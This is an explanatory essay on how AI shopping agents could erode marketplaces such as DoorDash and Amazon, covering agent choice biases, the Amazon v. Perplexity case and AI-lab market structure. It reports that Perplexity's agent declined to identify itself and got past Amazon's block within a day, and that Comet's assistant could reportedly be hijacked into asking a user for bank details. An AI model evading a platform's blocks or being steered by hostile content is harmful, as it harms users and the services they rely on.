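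If a few agents could do most of the jobs on a freelance site, clients would gain little from a million other workers, and the site's cross-side network effect would fade. Clients might still want its ratings, but Chiu and colleagues point out that ratings would be redundant if clients could check work perfectly and for free, and they suspect that agents would then compete on price alone. Records of past outcomes are therefore a lasting advantage only where the work is hard to check directly. Clients can test a program before paying for it, so these records matter less for software than for restaurants, where diners can't judge the cooking until the meal arrives.

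### Has a newcomer beaten an established marketplace this way?

As of December 2026, there appears to be no documented case of a newcomer using AI agents to recruit both sides of a marketplace and then displacing an established rival. The closest case is Stack Overflow's decline, but it lost its users to a product that doesn't need a community.

This is only weak evidence that agents can't do it. They have only recently become good enough to try, and DoorDash needed several years to overtake Grubhub. A company whose agents were signing up restaurants cheaply would also have little reason to tell its competitors.

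Better evidence would be how much newcomers spend to sign a restaurant that is still taking orders six months later, and to win a diner who keeps ordering after the vouchers run out. Both amounts should be falling if agents are making genuine participation cheaper. The number of sign-ups is a poor guide because agents can easily inflate it.

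## Who keeps the customer when an AI agent does the ordering?

An agent that works for the diner could hurt DoorDash more than an agent that works for a rival. It would still need DoorDash's restaurants and couriers, at least until other companies had enough of their own. But it could compare DoorDash with every competitor on every order and ignore the adverts, the suggested dessert and the loyalty scheme. DoorDash would still deliver food but would have much less influence over who orders what. The damage would depend on how much of a marketplace's profit comes from that influence, and on how well agents choose.

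### The "DoorDash problem"

The journalist Nilay Patel named this worry in Decoder's *The DoorDash Problem*, from late 2025. In his account, when people have an AI system order a sandwich instead of opening an app themselves, reviews, adverts, loyalty programmes and upselling stop influencing the purchase, and DoorDash has to compete with other sandwich suppliers on price.

Delivery apps would first lose the advantage of customers' habits, because an agent that checks four apps will notice a slightly higher fee that a regular customer would miss. Restaurants pay for the top of the screen because hungry people look there, so the apps would also earn less from advertising. Upselling also depends on people looking at the screen, some of whom add a drink when the app offers one at checkout.

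The customer relationship is harder to price. A company that deals directly with diners can sell them a subscription, such as DoorDash's DashPass, and learn what they like. If diners order through an agent, the agent's maker learns much of that instead.

Suppose a delivery company earns $5 on a meal after paying the courier, including $1.50 from adverts and extras. Its other costs are $4, so it makes a profit of $1. If an agent places the same order and buys only the meal, the company earns $3.50 and loses 50 cents. It could raise its fee, and its rivals might have to do the same because they would have lost advertising income too. Diners would then pay, through the higher fee, for costs that advertisers used to cover.

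A company that earns its money from transactions is less at risk. Oliver Kharraz, who runs the doctor-booking service Zocdoc, told Patel that agents clicking through its website would be free traffic. David Risher, Lyft's chief executive, expects people to go on asking for Lyft by name. If they do, the agent has nothing to compare, and the brand keeps its value even though nobody opens the app.

Patel also points out that agents depend on the companies they would weaken. Anyone can build an agent that orders a sandwich if DoorDash already keeps the list of menus, finds the courier, takes the payment and handles the complaint. Ania Smith, Taskrabbit's chief executive, also doubts that Apple would recruit and check thousands of workers itself. These are good reasons to expect AI companies to need somebody's couriers and workers, but weaker reasons to expect them to need DoorDash's, since an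 agent can order from any company that delivers to the right address.

### Citrini's scenario, step by step

Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) takes the problem much further. The essay is an imaginary memo from June 2028, when American unemployment has reached 10.2 percent, and its writers call it a scenario and not a prediction. Delivery apps collapse partway through:

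1. AI coding tools improve sharply in late 2025, and dozens of cheap rival apps open. They attract couriers by passing on 90 to 95 percent of the delivery fee.
2. By early 2027 most people use AI routinely. Qwen, Alibaba's family of AI models, gains an open-source shopping agent, and within weeks every major AI assistant can shop. Some agents run on phones, which makes them very cheap to use.
3. The agents work in the background and don't wait for instructions. For each meal they pick the lowest fee and fastest delivery, and profit margins collapse.
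4. Agents then avoid the 2 to 3 percent that card companies charge by paying in digital currencies.

Citrini groups DoorDash with businesses that profit from customers' inertia, such as insurers. In its scenario, agents shop around for insurance every year, and insurers lose the 15 to 20 percent of premiums they had earned from people who renewed without looking. Citrini exaggerates when it calls habitual loyalty to an app "the entire basis of the business model". Some diners open DoorDash out of habit, but they would soon stop if it had no restaurants.

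The newcomers in the scenario would also struggle to make money. An app that passes on 90 to 95 percent of a $5 delivery fee keeps 25 to 50 cents. If the whole order comes to $30, the card companies take 60 to 90 cents, so the app loses money even before refunds unless it also charges restaurants a commission. Paying in digital currencies would help, but in Citrini's sequence agents adopt them only after they control the ordering.

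In *The best is still hard to be*, Benn doubts that dozens of amateur programmers could recruit a network of 9 million delivery drivers. They wouldn't need to, because delivery networks are local and the couriers Citrini describes work for many apps at once.

The scenario is more persuasive about diners. In the invented budget for entering one city, $10 million of the $15 million recruitment cost goes to vouchers and advertising for diners. If agents find new apps by themselves, a newcomer might avoid most of that $10 million and be left mainly with the $5 million for signing restaurants. A diner's agent could therefore help a newcomer more than any agent the newcomer runs itself, provided the diner's agent will send orders to an unknown company.

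Linas reports in *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis* that 16 million people read the essay on X and that DoorDash's shares fell 6.6 percent. IBM's shares fell nearly 13 percent and shares in the investment firm KKR fell 9 percent, so the alarm went well beyond marketplaces. Investors may have sold because they believed the essay or because they expected others to, and we can't tell which from the fall in prices.

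The trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal within days. According to *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the firm said the essay ignored basic macroeconomics. But Citrini could be wrong about mass unemployment and still be right about delivery apps, because cheap software and widely used agents would be enough to put those apps in trouble.

### Does it matter what DoorDash built?

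Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, replied to the passage about DoorDash. Stratechery sums up his conclusion as "why DoorDash is going to be fine".

In *The fundamental error that doesn't exist*, Betteridge (2026) quotes the core of Thompson's reply to Citrini. Thompson complains that Citrini treats DoorDash as preying on weak-willed people and gives it no credit for bringing restaurant food to people's homes, finding new customers for restaurants and providing work for millions of drivers. Diners, restaurants and drivers all choose to use it. Thompson accepts that the company has some power over each group, but argues that this power comes from delivering value.

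Betteridge answers that past value doesn't prove present value. The post says Uber used investors' money to sell rides below cost and undermined local taxi firms. Once Uber dominated its main markets, fares rose and drivers' pay came under pressure. Betteridge acknowledges that competitors such as Bolt limit Uber's ability to do this in many cities. The post also says Thompson believes a company that was once useful has a right to extract money later, but Thompson doesn't claim this in the quoted passage.

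Both writers are partly concerned with whether DoorDash deserves its position, which makes no difference to an agent comparing tonight's prices. The history Thompson describes helps DoorDash only if it left the company with something rivals still lack, such as more couriers near the restaurant. If Betteridge is right that platforms come to charge more than they are worth, agents threaten them more. Suppose diners pay DoorDash $8 in fees for a delivery that a rival would make equally well for $6. Once agents compare the two, DoorDash could no longer charge the extra $2, but it could keep the order by matching the $6.

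### One delivery app or thirty?

Citrini expects agents to fragment the delivery market. The street model of competition between two platforms gives a less definite answer. What follows is an inference from that model, not a measured result.

In the model, a market tips to one platform when the network benefit, b, is greater than the strength of users' tastes, t. Part of t is attachment to a brand or a familiar screen, which need not influence an agent, so agents should lower t. With b at $2 and t at $3, two apps share a city. If agents lower t to $1, an app that starts with 60 percent of diners grows to 70 percent, then 90, then 100.

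But agents also make it easy to use several apps, which works against tipping. When a share m of restaurants is on both apps, b shrinks to b(1 − m). With t at $1, the market stays shared as long as more than half of the restaurants are on both. If every diner's agent checks both apps before every order, diners don't have to choose between them, so the larger app's longer list of restaurants doesn't lock them in.

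The apps would then compete mainly on price and speed, where small differences could matter a great deal. Without network effects, an app whose fee is 50 cents lower than its rival's gets a share of 1/2 + 0.50/(2t):

| Strength of tastes (t) | Share of the cheaper app |
|---|---|
| $3.00 | 58% |
| $1.00 | 75% |
| $0.50 | 100% |

A company with slightly lower costs, perhaps because its delivery routes are denser, could therefore win nearly every order, even though diners and restaurants were free to leave. It couldn't raise its fees much, though. If its rival is already charging as little as it can afford to, an increase of more than 50 cents would send the agents to the rival.

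In this version, Citrini is right that margins would be thin but wrong that there would be dozens of apps. More small apps could survive if couriers combined orders from different apps on one trip, because the apps would then share the benefit of having many orders close together.

### How well do agents choose?

So far the agents have picked the best offer every time. In experiments, they often haven't.

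*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) collects some of the evidence, including Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* experiment, in which customers' AI assistants dealt with the agents of competing businesses. The assistants tended to accept the first proposal they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality.

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* tested how AI models choose products from a list. Claude Sonnet 4 picked from the top half 77 percent of the time. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar preferences, and the bias persisted when the models read plain text instead of looking at a page. Those are 2025 models, and newer ones may choose better.

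This bias qualifies Patel's claim that advertising means nothing to agents. If an agent favours whatever is at the top of the list, a marketplace can still sell that position.

Affonso simulated a market in which a platform and its sellers learn this on their own. The market had six sellers of different quality, one platform and one shopping agent. The platform decided how much payments should influence its ranking, and the sellers decided how much to pay and how much to embellish their descriptions. Simple learning programs searched for the choices that earned the platform and sellers the most. Affonso averaged the results of 100 runs of 20,000 rounds each. Consumer surplus here means the quality of what the agent bought minus the price.

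| Who learned to exploit the agent | Consumer surplus | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.303 | |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Platform and sellers | 0.191 | −37.1% |

Sellers acting alone did not harm buyers, because the better sellers had higher margins and could spend more on their descriptions. Buyers were worse off when the platform based its ranking on payments. The agent's preference for high positions was enough by itself to cause a 29.4 percent loss.

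These losses came from biases that Affonso built into the agent, and they disappeared when Affonso removed the biases. The agent also had only one platform to buy from, so the simulation shows what a marketplace might do to an agent that can't leave. It doesn't test the case DoorDash fears, in which the agent can switch to another platform.

#### Agents that compare several platforms

Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation*, studied agents with a choice. In their simulations, 128 users each have an agent that asks between 2 and 32 platforms for a recommendation, over 4,096 rounds. Platforms can exaggerate, and the agent discovers the truth only about the item its user actually consumes. An item's advertised value is

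advertised value = r + λ(1 − r)

Here r is the item's true value to the user, from 0 to 1, and λ is how far the platform exaggerates. If every platform exaggerates as much as it can, every item has an advertised value of 1 and the agent chooses at random.

The agent can protect itself by estimating how much each platform exaggerates and subtracting that estimate from the platform's next claim. After each purchase, it moves the estimate a fifth of the way towards the exaggeration it has just found. Suppose an app claims its deliveries are worth 0.8 when they are really worth 0.6. If the estimate starts at zero, the agent subtracts 0.04 after one order, about 0.13 after five and about 0.18 after ten, close to the true gap of 0.2.

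This is slow when there are many apps. A household whose agent tried each of thirty apps five times would need 150 orders, or almost three years of weekly takeaways. Zheng and colleagues also prove that the number of purchases needed to guarantee a benefit grows in proportion to the number of platforms. But the agents they study keep separate records for each user. A company with millions of users could pool what its agents learn and identify a bad delivery app in days, which would give large agent companies an advantage over small ones.

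Without these records, users in the main simulation did worse on average than if they had stayed with one platform, no matter how many platforms their agents consulted. With the records, they gained 0.048 on average by the end, on the same 0-to-1 scale, but they were still losing after 64 rounds, and about a third never came out ahead.

A second simulation divided Amazon's listings of musical instruments among invented platforms. Comparing platforms brought no clear gain, with an uncertainty range from a loss of 0.016 to a gain of 0.0004, because their best offers were too similar. With sixteen platforms, even an agent that always found the best item would have gained only 0.039, and the agents lost more than that through randomness in their choices. When the researchers reduced this randomness, the average result became positive but was still too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

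Food delivery resembles the second market in one respect, because two apps often offer the same pizza from the same kitchen. But an agent can check the delivery fee before it orders, though it still has to trust a promise to deliver in 25 minutes or to refund a pizza that never comes. Agents should therefore put strong pressure on fees while leaving DoorDash some advantage from its record of reliability.

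### What the marketplaces have done

Many people had access to a shopping assistant before many used one to buy. Affonso reports that ChatGPT's shopping features were available to more than 700 million weekly users and that 250 million customers had used Rufus, Amazon's own assistant. Neither figure measures purchases. MBI Deep Dives' *Solving the "DoorDash Problem"*, an investor's newsletter from late 2025, quotes Amazon telling investors that search engines accounted for a very small part of its referral traffic, and outside agents for a very small part of that. Amazon added that these agents often got prices and delivery dates wrong.

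Those figures predate OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, two personal agents that people can use to buy things, so they are a poor guide to how much agents buy in December 2026.

The newsletter's author expected people to use AI mainly to narrow their choices, for example from about thirty similar suitcases to three, and then make the final decision themselves. That would hurt marketplaces less than letting an agent decide, because a shopper who comes to Amazon to choose between three suitcases can still see an advert and join Prime.

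Marketplaces also differ in how much they have to lose:

| Company | What agents could take away | What agents would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Part of about $113 billion a year in advertising and subscription fees | Wide selection and fast delivery |
| DoorDash | Habit, adverts, upselling and DashPass subscriptions | Couriers and connections to restaurants |
| Booking | Adverts, which bring in under 5 percent of revenue, and direct contact with travellers | Hotel rooms and help with bookings |
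| Airbnb | Direct contact with guests, but no advertising revenue | Homes that mostly have no website of their own |

Amazon's $113 billion in fees was 3.5 times its operating profit outside cloud computing, which was about $32 billion. Losing 29 percent of those fees without cutting any costs would wipe out that profit. The actual danger is smaller, because Prime subscriptions pay partly for delivery, and people may still want fast delivery when an agent does the shopping. But the risk helps explain why Amazon has resisted outside agents more than most, and has even sued the AI company Perplexity over one.

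Booking is more used to sharing its customers. About 35 to 40 percent of them already start planning somewhere other than its website or app, and it competes for them on Google. MBI Deep Dives argues that doing so inside ChatGPT needn't be worse, and could be cheaper if several chatbots replace one dominant search engine.

DoorDash has mostly welcomed agents. It told Patel that it had made its service available through ChatGPT, Google and Yelp. In Sacra's *Agent Lane for Commerce Sites*, David Mlcoch, whose company Asteroid automates web browsers, says DoorDash is also working to let agents use its website.

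DoorDash is also building its own replacement for the home screen. Lozo (2026) reported in June, in *DoorDash wants you to stop scrolling*, that the company had launched a chatbot that takes a description of what the diner wants to eat. If diners use DoorDash's chatbot instead of another company's, DoorDash keeps its relationship with them and can keep suggesting extras such as dessert.

Tony Xu, DoorDash's chief executive, argues in Restaurant Business' *Why DoorDash isn't afraid of AI shopping agents* that outside chatbots can't do everything needed to get a meal to a customer. His argument is a good answer to the fear that ChatGPT will replace DoorDash, but it doesn't address the fear that ChatGPT will send DoorDash only the orders on which DoorDash is cheapest. DoorDash also told Patel that it had continued to grow faster after each partner integration, but it might have done so without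 the partners.

#### When is an agent's order worth having?

Dara Khosrowshahi, Uber's chief executive, told Patel that Uber would at first charge agents nothing and measure whether they brought in new customers. If an agent did, Uber might pay its maker a commission of perhaps 5, 10 or 20 percent. If it only placed orders that people would have made in Uber's app anyway, Uber would charge it "a lot of money".

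In the earlier invented order, the delivery company earned $5 if the customer ordered directly and $3.50 if an agent did. Leaving other costs aside, the company therefore gains $3.50 on each agent order that is new and loses $1.50 on each one the customer would otherwise have placed directly. It gains overall if more than 30 out of 100 agent orders are new. If the agent's maker also takes $1 per order, more than 50 must be new.

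The answer will differ between companies. MBI Deep Dives suspects that few of ChatGPT's daily users regularly shop at Walmart, which has a partnership with OpenAI, while most already subscribe to Amazon Prime. The same agent could therefore bring Walmart new customers while Amazon only loses advertising revenue.

DoorDash's latest results show no sign of the collapse in Citrini's scenario. According to secwatch.observer, its revenue rose 34 percent in the third quarter of 2026 and came to about $4.63 an order. But acquisitions can account for some of the growth, and in the scenario, AI agents don't take over shopping until 2027.

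The maker of an AI agent could also take much of DoorDash's revenue per order by charging a fee. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, compared agents to credit cards, which shops accept because the extra sales are worth the fee. A card fee of 2 to 3 percent comes to 60 to 90 cents on a $30 meal. A 10 percent agent fee would be $3, nearly two thirds of DoorDash's revenue from an average order. DoorDash could refuse to pay that much if diners had several good agents to choose from, but refusing would be harder if nearly all diners used the same one.

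## May platforms shut AI agents out?

An AI agent can compare prices across delivery apps in seconds, which makes switching between platforms easy. But if the law treats the agent as another company's program rather than as its user's tool, a platform can refuse to deal with it, and the customer has to compare prices by hand. American courts have been considering this question since November 2025, when Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity. By December 2026, Amazon had failed to get a lasting order against Perplexity's agent, but no court had required Amazon to let agents in.

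### Amazon against Perplexity

The dispute began a year before the lawsuit. According to *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer, Perplexity was placing orders for its users in November 2024 through a few Amazon accounts that it managed. Amazon complained that customers could have trouble returning goods, and Perplexity agreed to stop unless the two companies reached an agreement.

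In 2025 Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional AI assistant that can shop in the user's own Amazon account. According to the appeals court's opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), the assistant takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Amazon wanted the assistant to identify itself in the line of text that tells a website which browser is visiting. This would have let Amazon block the assistant, and Perplexity chose not to do it. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports Amazon's account that it then put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it.

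Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. To win under the federal law, Amazon has to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Amazon counted the hours its staff spent blocking Comet as part of that loss. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports Perplexity's reply that Amazon was trying to suppress a competing product that undermined its advertising and upselling.

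Much of the case depends on what "access" means. Perplexity argued that its computers never entered Amazon's, because Amazon sent its pages to the customer's computer and the assistant passed on screenshots from there. Perplexity compared this to Apple's Safari browser filling in a shopper's address at checkout. Amazon answered that Safari only displays pages, whereas Comet's assistant moves around the store by itself, on instructions from Perplexity's servers. Amazon relied on a 2016 case in which the same appeals court held a company called Power Ventures liable. Power Ventures had kept sending promotional messages through its users' Facebook accounts after Facebook told it to stop.

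Judge Maxine Chesney thought the question was close but sided with Amazon on 9 March 2026. She ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and to destroy the Amazon data they had collected. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that under her ruling an agent could break the law even with the customer's permission. The order never took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on 17 March that the appeals court had suspended it.

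On 4 August three appeals judges cancelled the order. The law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, so they asked who had done so. They reasoned that the assistant is a tool and that the user is the one who enters Amazon's store with its help. They also followed the rule that courts read an ambiguous criminal law in favour of the accused. Amazon's reading might have made ordinary shoppers accomplices to a federal crime. The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, because only one of the security risks its expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon.

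The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group whose brief the judges quoted, welcomed the decision, arguing that it is legally and technically right because users operate the tool. A software industry association disagreed and asked the court to reconsider. In its brief, quoted in MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026), it complained of "profound uncertainty" about when a company is responsible for what its agent does.

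The association has a point. The decision depends heavily on the route the data took. Comet runs on the customer's computer, but a company could run a very similar assistant from its own data centre, whose machines would contact Amazon's directly. The legal answer might then change, even though the shopper would notice little difference. The judges said they were not deciding cases with other facts.

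On 10 September the court refused Amazon's request for a rehearing, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, as *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports. The case is back in the trial court, which had apparently not ruled on the new complaint by early December 2026.

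### How platforms refuse agents

Perplexity's victory removed one legal means of keeping agents out, but it didn't give agents a right of access. On 20 September Amazon blocked Meta's Muse agent, after Meta had declined to remove Amazon from it. Customers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent was violating the store's conditions of use. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency. Amazon told reporters that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that Muse can use passwords without seeing them.

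The mildest way for a website to refuse an agent is a robots.txt file, which asks automated visitors to avoid certain pages but cannot force them to. In August 2025 Amazon used one to turn away bots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*. A website can also look for signs of automated browsing or ask visitors to prove that they are human, though that test annoys real customers.

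Terms of service are a stronger tool, and the August decision left them intact. Smith noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its agreements with users. But those agreements most clearly bind Amazon's customers, and a retailer gains little by suing customers or closing their accounts. To use the terms against Perplexity or Meta, Amazon would have to persuade a court that those companies had accepted the terms themselves or had wrongly led customers to break them.

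Platforms can also admit agents on conditions, usually through a partner interface. This connects the platform's computers directly to those of an approved company, so the agent can receive prices and send orders without clicking through the website. This can be safer, because the agent may not need the customer's password. The platform also chooses its partners, sets a fee and decides what the agent sees. It could admit an agent that shows its adverts and refuse one that sorts everything by price. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October 2025 that the company was talking to possible partners.

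Amazon defends its right to refuse AI agents by comparing them to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part. DoorDash is an awkward example for Amazon, since it grew partly by listing restaurants that had never signed up. If restaurants had been able to refuse at the start, DoorDash would have found it harder to build up its listings. Amazon also has its own agent, Buy For Me, which buys goods from other companies' websites.

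### When does refusing pay?

A platform that refuses an agent may also lose the customer. In the invented example of a delivery company, an order was worth $5 when the diner placed it directly and $3.50 when an agent did. Suppose 100 regular diners start using an agent that compares the company with its rivals. If the company admits the agent and still gets 80 of the 100 orders, it earns $280. If it refuses the agent, it earns $5 from each diner who returns to its own app, so it earns more by refusing if more than 56 of them return.

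If the agent finds better offers elsewhere, it might leave the company only 40 orders, worth $140. The company would then earn more by refusing the agent if at least 29 diners came back. The companies that would lose the most orders to comparison therefore have the strongest reason to prevent it, as long as some of their customers are loyal.

This may help explain why Amazon and DoorDash have behaved differently. Amazon has more advertising income to protect, and it can expect many Prime subscribers whose agents it blocks to return. A small delivery app that refused agents would probably just lose orders. DoorDash is in between, and might become less welcoming to agents if they began to send many of its regular customers to cheaper rivals.

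### What portability laws require

European law gives users and rivals more rights than American law does, but most of those rights concern data. The main rules are in the Digital Markets Act, which applies to "gatekeepers", very large platforms that the European Commission has designated. The gatekeepers it named in 2023 and 2024 include Amazon and Booking but not DoorDash.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it opens up |
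|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | Almost any company that holds personal data about people in the EU | A copy of the data a person has provided, sent straight to another company where that is technically feasible |
| Digital Markets Act, portability | Gatekeepers, including Amazon's marketplace and Booking | Continuous access to data from users' and sellers' activity, for them and for companies they authorise |
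| Digital Markets Act, interoperability | Gatekeepers' operating systems and virtual assistants | The phone features that the gatekeeper's own services use |
| Digital Markets Act, search data | Google Search | Anonymised data on searches, clicks and rankings, for rival search engines on fair terms |
| US judgment against Google | Google | Parts of its search index and some data on how people use its results, for qualified competitors |

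Under the portability rule, a customer could let an agent read their Amazon order history. That would help the agent recommend products, but the rule doesn't clearly entitle it to place orders. Sellers may benefit more. A seller who could take a verified sales record to a new marketplace would not have to start there without a reputation, if the marketplace trusted the record.

In January 2026 the Commission opened two proceedings to specify what Google must do under the Act. One concerned the Android features that Google's Gemini assistant uses and rival assistants want. The other covered search data, including whether makers of AI chatbots qualify to receive it. Both proceedings are about phones and search, so whatever terms the Commission sets, a rival assistant could work smoothly on an Android phone and still be shut out of Amazon's store.

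Ordinary competition law has come closer to addressing whether platforms may refuse access to AI agents. In October 2025 Meta changed the terms of WhatsApp's interface for businesses to exclude rival general-purpose chatbots. Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the change that December, and in February 2026 the Commission told Meta that it intended to impose a similar measure. Meta was defending this ban a few months before Amazon shut out Meta's own assistant. Both regulators' cases rest on Meta's dominant position, so they would be a poor precedent for action against a delivery app with several strong rivals.

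American courts rarely make a company deal with its competitors. The Google search case is an exception because Judge Amit Mehta found in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. In September 2025 he ordered Google to share some data and to supply search results to qualified competitors on commercial terms. He also banned exclusive distribution deals for Google's search engine and Gemini, but he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

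The data order addresses an advantage that grows with use. Search engines use records of what people click to improve their results, so the one with the most users has the most data. A rival can use a copy of those records immediately. A new delivery company would gain less from DoorDash's records, because it would still have to sign up restaurants.

### Should the law open platforms to agents?

A right of access would make it easier for new delivery apps to enter the market, because diners could try them through their agents without giving up their old app. It would also have benefits outside shopping. Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) warns that Amazon's reading of the hacking laws would discourage public-interest journalism and research.

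Security is the strongest argument for letting platforms refuse agents. Kaba cites reports that attackers could hijack Comet's assistant to steal data, and that Comet had opened an obviously fraudulent email, visited the site it linked to and asked the user for bank details. A platform that can't tell agents from people will find such attacks harder to stop, and its staff will have to deal with the customers who lose money. Privacy is also a concern, since an agent inside an Amazon account can see years of purchases.

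Amazon also says it has spent billions of dollars on its shopping experience and that Comet makes it worse. For example, Comet doesn't offer to add an item to a delivery already on its way. A worse experience is a weak reason for a ban, because customers who dislike it can stop using Comet. Amazon's investment is a stronger reason. If agents could use the store without showing customers the adverts that help pay for it, Amazon would have less incentive to improve it, and investors would have less incentive to fund the next marketplace. A right of access with a reasonable fee would preserve some of that incentive, though a regulator might have to decide what fee is reasonable.

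Lawmakers could also require agents to identify themselves and meet a security standard, and forbid platforms from blocking agents that do both. That would address Amazon's complaint about disguised agents and Perplexity's fear of being blocked. The rule would be hard to enforce, because a platform that wants to keep a competitor out can nearly always find a security flaw to complain about.

### Would refusal keep users where they are?

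If platforms have to admit agents, diners become much easier to move to a new delivery network. The newcomer would still have to recruit restaurants and couriers, so the claim that a network's participants are hard to assemble would rest mainly on those two groups.

Even if platforms may refuse agents, diners won't necessarily stay, because newcomers will welcome the agents that DoorDash turns away. A diner then has to choose between DoorDash and everything the agent can reach. Suppose DoorDash has 3,600 restaurants in a city and 2,400 of them are also on newcomers' apps. A diner who stays with the agent gives up 1,200 restaurants, which is a real loss. If restaurants' own agents then list another 1,000 of them on the new apps, the diner gives up only 200 and has little reason to return to DoorDash. To prevent that, DoorDash would need exclusive contracts with restaurants, which can otherwise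 give their menus to anyone.

For now, a right to refuse agents would probably protect Airbnb better than DoorDash, because most Airbnb homes have no website of their own. An agent that Airbnb refuses can book these homes only if the hosts also list them elsewhere. Airbnb will lose some of this advantage if hosts use agents to list their homes on several sites.

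## Is the market for AI models itself winner-take-all?

A marketplace that dislikes one agent maker's terms can deal with another, unless only one company makes agents that people want to use. Some economists fear that the AI industry could end up that way even without runaway progress, because training a model is expensive, models may improve as more people use them, customers may find it hard to leave, and the largest agent may get the best prices from shops. By late 2026, no single company had won the market. Anthropic and OpenAI had similar revenue, many businesses used both, and the top-ranked model could change from month to month.

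### Is AI a natural monopoly?

An industry is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more firms could. This happens easily when a product is expensive to create but cheap to supply. If a lab spends F on training a model, and each task then costs c in computing, the average cost of q tasks is

average cost = F/q + c

If a model costs $1 billion to train and 1 cent a task to run, a lab that handles 100 billion tasks has an average cost of 2 cents a task. If two labs each train such a model and split the tasks equally, their average cost is 3 cents, so a lab with the whole market could undercut them both.

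Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, base much of their case for concentration on this cost structure. They add that one model can edit a letter, plan a holiday and check computer code, so a lab can spread its training costs over many industries. Spending on computing for the leading models has also roughly tripled each year. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*, a press summary of their research, warns that one or two providers could control a significant part of the economy.

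The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib (2026) disagree. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, an essay for the Minnesota Law Review, they argue that the answer depends on how large the training cost is relative to the market. They put the cost of training GPT-5 at perhaps $1 billion and the cost of running OpenAI's models for its users at around $5 billion, and they expected the company to take in more than $13 billion in 2025. If a second lab trained an equally expensive model and took half the customers, the total cost of training and running the models would rise from $6 billion to $7 billion, which revenue would still comfortably cover.

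On these figures, the market is still a natural monopoly by the strict definition, because the second lab spends an extra $1 billion and saves nothing. Goldstein and Salib compare AI to a ping-pong ball factory that has reached its capacity, where a second firm can build the next factory as cheaply as the first firm could. This is true of the data centres that serve customers, but a lab doesn't have to train its model again when it needs more capacity. Their figures do support the conclusion that the waste from duplicate training may be small enough for several labs to survive.

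It is less clear whether it will stay small. To stay competitive, a lab must pay for more than a training run, including researchers, experiments and early work on the next model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave an invented example in February 2026, in the interview that Patel published as *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. In it, a lab spends $100 billion a year on computing, half to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, and half for training.

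If a second lab with the same $50 billion training budget took half of those customers, the two labs' computing would cost $150 billion in total, and neither would make a profit. If the market doubled to $300 billion, serving it would cost $100 billion, and the remaining $200 billion could pay for four labs' training. But if each lab responded by doubling its training budget, that money would cover only two labs, so a growing market doesn't guarantee more competitors. Amodei expects training budgets to level off eventually, because they can't keep growing faster than the economy.

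### Why costs might leave three or four labs

Amodei told Patel that he doesn't expect AI to be a monopoly. He thinks network effects create monopolies like Facebook, while high entry costs lead to a small number of suppliers. His example was cloud computing, in which companies rent computers over the internet from "three, maybe four" big providers. A newcomer would need perhaps $100 billion and a lot of expertise, and its entry would reduce the profits available.

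Amodei has an interest in forecasting three or four profitable companies, because predicting a monopoly would alarm regulators and predicting perfect competition would alarm investors. He joked that his lawyers never want him to say the word "monopoly". But the forecast is based on a standard economic model, named after Augustin Cournot, in which each firm decides how much to sell while taking its rivals' sales into account.

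In an invented market, nobody buys an hour of AI work at $13, and each $1 off the price sells another billion hours. An hour costs $1 to supply, and each lab spends $5 billion a year on training. With n labs, Cournot's model gives a price of

price = 1 + 12/(n + 1)

| Number of labs | Price of an hour | Each lab's profit before training | Each lab's profit after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7.00 | $36 billion | $31 billion |
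| 2 | $5.00 | $16 billion | $11 billion |
| 3 | $4.00 | $9 billion | $4 billion |
| 4 | $3.40 | $5.8 billion | $0.8 billion |
| 5 | $3.00 | $4 billion | −$1 billion |

Four labs can make a profit here, but a fifth would lose money. One lab could still supply the whole market at a lower cost than four, so a market can be a natural monopoly in the strict sense and still have several firms. If training cost $20 billion instead, even two labs would lose money, so only one would stay.

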